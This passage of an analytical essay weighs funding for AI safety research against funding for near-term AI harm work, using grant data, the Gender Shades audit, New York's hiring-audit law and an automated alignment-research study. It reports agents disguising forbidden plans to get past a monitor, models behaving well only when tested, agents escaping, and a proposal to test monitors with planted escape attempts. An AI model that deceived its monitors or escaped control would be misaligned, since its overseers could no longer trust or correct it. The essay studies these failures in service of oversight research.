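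The People-First AI Fund fits the category even less well. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that its first $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, so recipients can spend them on work unrelated to harm from AI.

Humanity AI (2026) invited projects on labour, education and culture. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million and lists audits among the eligible technical work. But it excludes projects that are only research, and it requires the people affected to lead the work. A team of computer scientists who wanted to audit hiring software and publish the results would probably not have qualified unless workers or job applicants had helped to set the agenda.

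### Counting papers instead of dollars

The split among papers is very different. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found about 2,870 that used only safety terms, 2,960 that used only ethics terms and 610 that used both. Together, these made up only 6 per cent of the papers they searched.

Several facts make the near-equality less surprising. Universities and companies pay for most conference papers through salaries, which neither table above includes. Donors also pay for things other than papers, such as training courses and policy advice. And the count ends before most of the money committed in 2026 could have produced any papers.

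Paper counts are a rough measure of effort. An experiment on a large model can use far more computing power than an audit of a hiring tool, so equal numbers of papers don't mean equal spending. The search also missed law and sociology journals, where much work on discrimination appears, and the online forums where many safety researchers publish.

Counting university research as well as the money would narrow the gap but not close it. If each paper costs $100,000, a figure invented for illustration, research over six years would add about $49 million a year to the ethics side and $48 million to the safety side. AI safety's lead over Humanity AI's yearly average would fall from about 18 times to about 13 times.

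### Whether to count regulators and moderators

Many people whose job is to reduce near-term harms work outside charities. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, had a budget of $455 million in 2024. In January 2024, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told the US Senate that the company expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety that year. The next table adds these sums one at a time.

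| What counts as near-term spending | Total a year | AI safety funders' $1.85B as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's average | $100M | 18.5 |
| With the People-First AI Fund | $150M | 12 |
| With the whole discrimination regulator | $605M | 3 |
| With all of TikTok's trust and safety work | $2.6B | 0.7 |

The last two rows are deliberately generous to the near-term side, since most discrimination complaints don't involve software and people made most of what moderators remove. The table also mixes years. It undercounts the safety side by leaving out what AI companies spend on their own alignment researchers and the computing power they use. Companies seldom publish that cost, so nobody can say with confidence which side receives more money in total.

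A foundation can get a more useful answer by counting only spending that might do the same job as its grant. TikTok's moderators don't examine hiring software, so their budget is irrelevant to the audit. The discrimination regulator's budget is relevant only to the extent that it could pay for testing such software. Research inside OpenAI or Anthropic on detecting when a model has escaped is directly relevant to the second application, especially if the company would publish it.

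### What the growth does to the next dollar

In the three-factor formula, an extra dollar counts for less the more money a field already has. If every 1 per cent increase in resources solves the same share of the problem, however large the field already is, returns are logarithmic, and

**value of the next dollar ∝ (importance × tractability) / current spending**

When spending rises from $400 million to $1 billion, roughly the change in Coefficient's budget, the next dollar is worth 400/1,000, or 40 per cent, of what it was. For AI safety to keep its former priority relative to causes whose value hasn't changed, its importance times its tractability would have to be 2.5 times what it was. The result depends on the figures used.

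| Measure of spending | From | To | Next dollar's value, compared with before | Rise needed in importance × tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, rounded, 2025 to 2026 | $400M | $1B | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Coefficient, same work in both years, 2025 to 2026 | $351M | $1B | 35% | 2.8 times |
| Coefficient, same work in both years, 2024 to 2026 | $168M | $1B | 17% | 6 times |
| All funders on Manifund's list, 2025 to 2026 | $566M | $1.85B | 31% | 3.3 times |

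A funder could arrive at a 2.5-fold rise if she now thinks catastrophe twice as likely as she did in 2025, which doubles her estimate of importance, and also thinks the work 25 per cent more tractable. She might think it more tractable because researchers can now study agents that have escaped, whereas before July they had to rely mostly on staged tests. But if she already expected all this in 2025, she has no reason to raise either estimate, and the new money should make her less eager to add her own.

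The change also has to be compared with changes in spending on other causes. If spending on near-term harms had doubled over the same year, AI safety would need a rise of only 1.25 times to keep its place relative to them. A cause can also become much less neglected and still come first. If the next dollar for AI safety did ten times as much good as the next dollar for an audit in 2025, and nothing else changed, it would still do four times as much now.

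Coefficient applies the same reasoning to other causes. When asked in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) why it doesn't spend more on American democracy, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the subject is "not as neglected". This argument increasingly applies to AI safety.

### Why returns might not be logarithmic

Nobody has shown that AI safety research has logarithmic returns, and modest changes to that assumption greatly affect the estimated value of more spending. If the value of the next dollar falls in inverse proportion to the square root of spending, the rise from $400 million to $1 billion reduces it to 63 per cent of its old value. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square of spending, the same rise reduces it to 16 per cent.

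There is some reason to fear the steeper fall. Coefficient says it is limited more by staff time than by money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the organisation, explains that Coefficient closed one call for proposals so that its staff could look for founders instead. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* adds that most of the work Coefficient wants done attracts no promising applications. When people are scarcer than money, some of any extra money goes on paying the same people more. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to compete for talent by offering higher salaries, which may bring in good researchers from AI companies or just make existing research more expensive.

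Growth could also make each dollar more useful for a time. Some experiments need more computing power than a small organisation can afford, and researchers take less career risk by entering a field with more employers. Coefficient argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Its grants also run over several years, so actual spending in 2026 has risen less than commitments, which suggests a smaller fall in the usefulness of each extra dollar.

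AI safety may receive more money from the planned share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the sales would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10 per cent a year and 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion annually, doubling this year's expected total. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar would then halve again. The 5 per cent is an invented figure, and the share sales may not happen as planned, but the possibility is a reason to give soon to projects that need money early.

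### Gaps inside a well-funded field

It is hard to judge a whole field's funding from one funder's budget, or a single project's chances from the field's total. While Coefficient was looking for applicants, smaller funds were turning them away. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new fund with $1 million to spend, received 581 applications this year. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33, at about $30,000 each, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the same average size would have cost less than $2 million. A fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

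Both accounts can be true. Coefficient mostly wants organisations that can use millions of dollars well, while many applicants to small funds want a few months' salary. A reviewer's endorsement doesn't prove that a project is good, but it suggests that a donor with a small budget could still find work that the billion dollars hasn't reached.

Other gaps come from what the largest funder can't or won't support. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, listed political campaigns, which foundations can't fund, and think tanks outside the United States that don't want to seem influenced by an American donor. *Help us find founders* still lists policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft as gaps.

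The team studying loss of control doesn't obviously fall into any of these gaps. It could apply to the German investor Jan Beckers' new fund, which lists loss of control among its subjects and aims to reply within 21 days, or to BlueDot, which gives new projects up to $200,000. Before paying for the study, the foundation should ask the team who else has seen the application and what they decided. If another funder would have paid, the foundation's grant mainly saves that funder money. If several have refused, the foundation should find out why. It should ask the audit team the same questions, although that team has fewer places to apply.

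### Whose money it is

Coefficient accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total on Manifund's list and 54 per cent of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended this year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is giving the rest. Both men help fund Lightcone Commons.

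Critics object that a few donors can decide which dangers an entire field studies, because researchers who need grants will learn what the donors like. Observer points out that some of the founders and investors speeding up AI also pay for work on its effects. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* looks ahead to the expected share sales and argues that scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their valuations, so a crash would cut the audit budget just when audits were most needed.

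TNW's worry is mostly about the future, since the fortune behind Coefficient comes from Facebook. A crash would make scrutiny more urgent if a serious accident caused it, but less urgent if shares fell because AI progress had stalled, since there would be less danger to investigate.

Donors' power over what grantees do is easier to document than any bias in favour of AI companies. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements. Donors are entitled to do that, but other applicants will have noticed. On the other hand, Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which would cost AI companies money.

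Funders have tried to limit conflicts of interest in several ways. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. Coefficient said in October that, by default, it and the couple's foundation will keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that they don't profit from the policies they fund. This removes one conflict of interest but doesn't cover wealth that future donors hold in Anthropic or OpenAI. Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, and says no single donor dominates its budget.

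In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded" and said that more funders would make the coalition more effective. New donors would reduce the field's dependence on one couple. But if most of them made their money from Anthropic shares, the field would depend more on the industry it is supposed to watch.

Humanity AI is partly a response to the same concern. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI's members as wanting to reduce developers' control over the technology. But near-term work also has ties to the industry. The OpenAI Foundation has awarded $50 million to community groups, six times what Humanity AI's pooled fund had awarded by May. Sam Altman gave $14 million towards a large study of cash payments, a possible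 remedy for lost work.

A foundation whose endowment has nothing to do with AI can therefore offer either team credibility, which is scarcer than money. Auditors who accuse an employer's software of discrimination, and investigators who report that a company lost control of its agents, will be more believable if none of their funders owns shares in the company involved.

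## Which problems extra money can help solve now

In June 2023 Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who audits AI systems, complained that talk of extinction distracts people from near-term harms, which she called "those tractable areas that we could start working on today". Even if she is wrong about the distraction, she may be right that near-term problems are easier to solve, which matters more than the distraction to a foundation with one grant to give.

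To compare how tractable the two teams' problems are, the foundation would need to know how much the same increase in spending would reduce unfair rejections and how much it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has these figures, and both teams rely on indirect measures. An audit team can at least count how many applicants of each race or sex the software rejects, but software that rejects men and women at equal rates may still reject the wrong people. Safety researchers can't count catastrophes that never happened, so they count how often a model lies, breaks rules or helps with a crime during tests. A model may pass every test and still do harm in a way nobody thought to test.

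### An audit that companies acted on

Some of the best evidence for Raji's claim comes from her own work. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Their study, Gender Shades, used portraits of members of parliament, of whom 45 per cent were women and 46 per cent had darker skin. In some of the collections researchers normally used, only about 5 per cent of faces had darker skin.

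Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, the following February. By August all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these on the same portraits. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong, and the gap in percentage points between the groups on which it did worst and best.

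| Product | Errors, May 2017 | Errors, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The auditors had not shared the test portraits with the companies, so the companies can't simply have trained their products on them.

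Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, far more than Microsoft's or Face++'s did by then. This suggests that being named in public helped push companies to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both may have been improving too, from a worse starting point.

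Fewer errors on portraits also don't guarantee less harm. Better face analysis could make it easier for police to watch the people whom older products misread. A ban deals with that surveillance directly, which a more accurate product can't do. Prospect, a British magazine, counted more than 20 American cities and states that had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition.

### A law that few employers visibly obeyed

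Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for the audit results and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

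The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can rent the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their own procedures. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding something or has nothing to audit. The researchers call this "null compliance".

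The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' acceptance rates is a reason to investigate. If software accepts 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it.

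Employers had a reason not to publish audits under Local Law 144. The law doesn't ban discriminatory software, but a published audit with bad results could help someone sue under laws that ban discrimination. The fine for ignoring Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which may be much less than a lawsuit would cost. The city department that enforces the law waits for complaints and has no power to look for violations itself. As far as the researchers knew, it had received no complaints.

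For Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru chose which products to test, whereas New York's audit law let employers decide whether it applied to them. Gender Shades also gave three competitors the same test and named them together, so each had reason to worry about losing customers to the others. New York has no central list of audits, and Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

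IBM, Microsoft and Megvii could also repair their own products, but most New York employers rent their software. Neither the employers nor their auditors can usually see how the supplier trained it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

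The students searched only about four months after the law took effect, and nobody measured whether employers had begun to hire more fairly. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which may have helped some applicants without producing any audit. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller still found significant gaps in enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). The Illinois law that took effect the next month bans the discriminatory use of AI, so an audit that found bias there would be evidence of a violation.

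So Raji was right about some near-term problems, but a harm can be present and well documented and still be hard to reduce. The foundation's audit team could follow the example of Gender Shades by renting several competing hiring products, giving them the same invented applications, and naming the makers. It would need legal advice, since auditors who use a product in unusual ways may breach its terms of service or American computer-crime law. The team also plans to test for disability discrimination, which New York's audits don't have to cover.

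### Failures that researchers can now produce

Until recently, safety researchers had little to audit. The paperclip machine was a thought experiment, so nobody could redesign it and check whether it still resisted being switched off. With language models, researchers can test milder versions of the behaviour they feared. They can put a model under pressure and count how often it says something false when it has the information to know better. They can also give it a chance to gain an advantage by covert or harmful means, count how often it takes it, then change its training and count again.

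Models now do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced several safety failures in other models with little human help. Anthropic has also reported that its agents did better than human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Models already help to build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can speed up alignment research enough to keep pace.

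The most detailed test so far came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small, openly available models. These included deception, power seeking and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Two of the others, social bias and violations of privacy, are central concerns of the AI ethics community. The agents worked on one failure at a time:

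1. Four agents searched the published research and wrote a survey of it.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a more capable model's answers.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

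The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

**gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed three-quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure. If a method failed to improve the model on even one test, its combined score was zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

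The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

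The agents' lead over human researchers on deception was smaller than Anthropic's chart suggests. The chart shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per cent, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, so at least one researcher came fairly close.

The contest was also uneven because the human researchers submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure and kept the best. With that many attempts, some of the highest scores will be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues admit both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

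The costs are more useful to a funder. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. The $960 excludes the chips and the labour of building and checking the tests, but it still pays for a great many attempts.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), and excluded those attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The agents tended to reveal what they were doing in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not.

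### Whether the fixes will work on more capable models

People who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about models more capable than today's, so a fix that works only on small models is of limited use to them. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals. But most of the originals had only two to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so even the larger models were small.

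A second experiment came closer to the real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found about 2,400 training examples that together closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent.

This result is impressive but less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the weaker model, Sonnet, was almost as capable as the stronger one, Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of capability. Second, Sonnet was trying to raise its score on Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations, and the 65 per cent figure also came from Petri. The audit was therefore not an independent check, although it had been one in the experiments on small models.

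A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. In the experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, but this helps only to the extent that they can detect such awareness. They also did not test whether the improvements survive heavy later training on other tasks, which companies routinely do.

Researchers already had tests for every failure in the study, but they may not have tests for the most dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues expect that some of these will appear only when agents work for days. OpenAI's agents planned their attack on Hugging Face over several days. Half an hour of training followed by short tests would be a poor way to find or correct such behaviour. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably"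 and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well, which is much closer to what the experiments support.

### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Safety research can make progress and still not need a foundation's money. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety tests measure anything that companies wouldn't achieve just by building more capable models. They worked in three steps:

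1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine.
2. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and zero means no relation.

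Many researchers treated how well a model satisfies people's preferences as a measure of alignment, but two tests of this had correlations of 79 and 62 per cent with capability. Ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the alignment tests were measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety tests too, and used the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company can train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the model as safer. A grant to raise the same score would pay for work the company was going to do anyway for its customers.

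The models in that study are long out of date, and it compares different models rather than testing how a treatment changes a single model. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after half an hour of training, so a general rise in capability is unlikely to explain their results. But customers dislike models that invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page, and companies will probably pay to fix such failures. The August study itself came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

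The same doubt could apply to Gender Shades. The companies had a commercial reason to improve their products before anyone complained, since the new versions made fewer mistakes overall and were presumably easier to sell. Yet they had been selling products that failed badly on darker-skinned women, and Amazon and Kairos were still doing so in August 2018. Even with a commercial reason to fix a fault, companies may do little until someone measures it publicly. A foundation can often achieve more by paying to measure a fault than by paying to fix it, particularly when the company doesn't want it examined.

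### What limits how much money each side can use

The shortage of staff that troubles Coefficient Giving is partly a shortage of people to devise and try methods, and agents can now do some of that work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. Extra money can therefore buy more attempts without more researchers, but it can't so easily buy the expertise to know which failures matter and whether a test measures them. Audits of hiring need specialists in employment law and statistics, but people with less expertise can still contribute a lot, as the New York students did for course credit.

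Computing power is a small expense in hiring audits and the simplest safety experiments. About 150 half-hour attempts take 75 hours on a single chip. The cost rises quickly with the size of the model and the length of the task. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work on each of two larger open models for a week. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, even a hundred attempts would take 300 days of running time, and money for computing would matter a great deal.

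Access to models is harder to buy. No outside team could have repeated the experiment on Opus 4.8, whatever its budget, because the experiment needed an unreleased version that only Anthropic had. An essay in Time argues that independent audits, having exposed bias in facial recognition, could also catch AI systems that subvert human control. But Gender Shades needed only the access that any paying customer had, whereas an auditor who wants to know how a company monitors its own agents needs the company's permission. Companies sometimes agree, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they let METR in, but they set conditions, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report. A grant that pays for ten investigators is mostly wasted if the company will admit only two.

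Political opposition limits work on both near-term harms and long-term risk when a project depends on a law. New York's officials postponed Local Law 144 twice before it took effect, and the final rules left employers much discretion. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, federal work on discrimination and on safety reporting ended on the same day. Safety projects that need several governments to agree are even more vulnerable to political opposition. A foundation can pay engineers to develop equipment that governments could use to check each other's data centres, but the equipment won't slow AI development until governments decide to use it. Public comparisons of products are appealing largely because they don't need a legislature's consent.

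### Projects with evidence behind them

For near-term harms, the evidence best supports repeated public tests of competing products that outsiders can buy and makers can fix. That evidence is one before-and-after study of three companies, and makers of hiring software might be less willing to fix their products than makers of face analysis were. It is still stronger than the evidence for paying employers' auditors to produce more reports under a law like New York's. The hiring team would strengthen its application by including money for a second round of tests, because without one the foundation would not learn whether the products had changed.

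Research on long-term risk has made its best-documented progress on failures that researchers can already define and measure. AI companies have their own reasons to fix many of these, so a foundation would usually do better to pay for tests of failures that no test yet covers. It could also fund research on AI control, which tests safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against its developers.

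A team studying loss of control could plant simulated escape attempts among the records of ordinary AI agents and count how many a company's monitoring system catches. It should also count false alarms. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted attempts but also flags 1 per cent of a million harmless sessions, the company's staff will have 10,000 false alarms to check. The team could report both numbers within a year and repeat the test on each new model. It would learn less about an agent capable enough to study the monitor and avoid it, because the team can plant only the escapes it thinks of.
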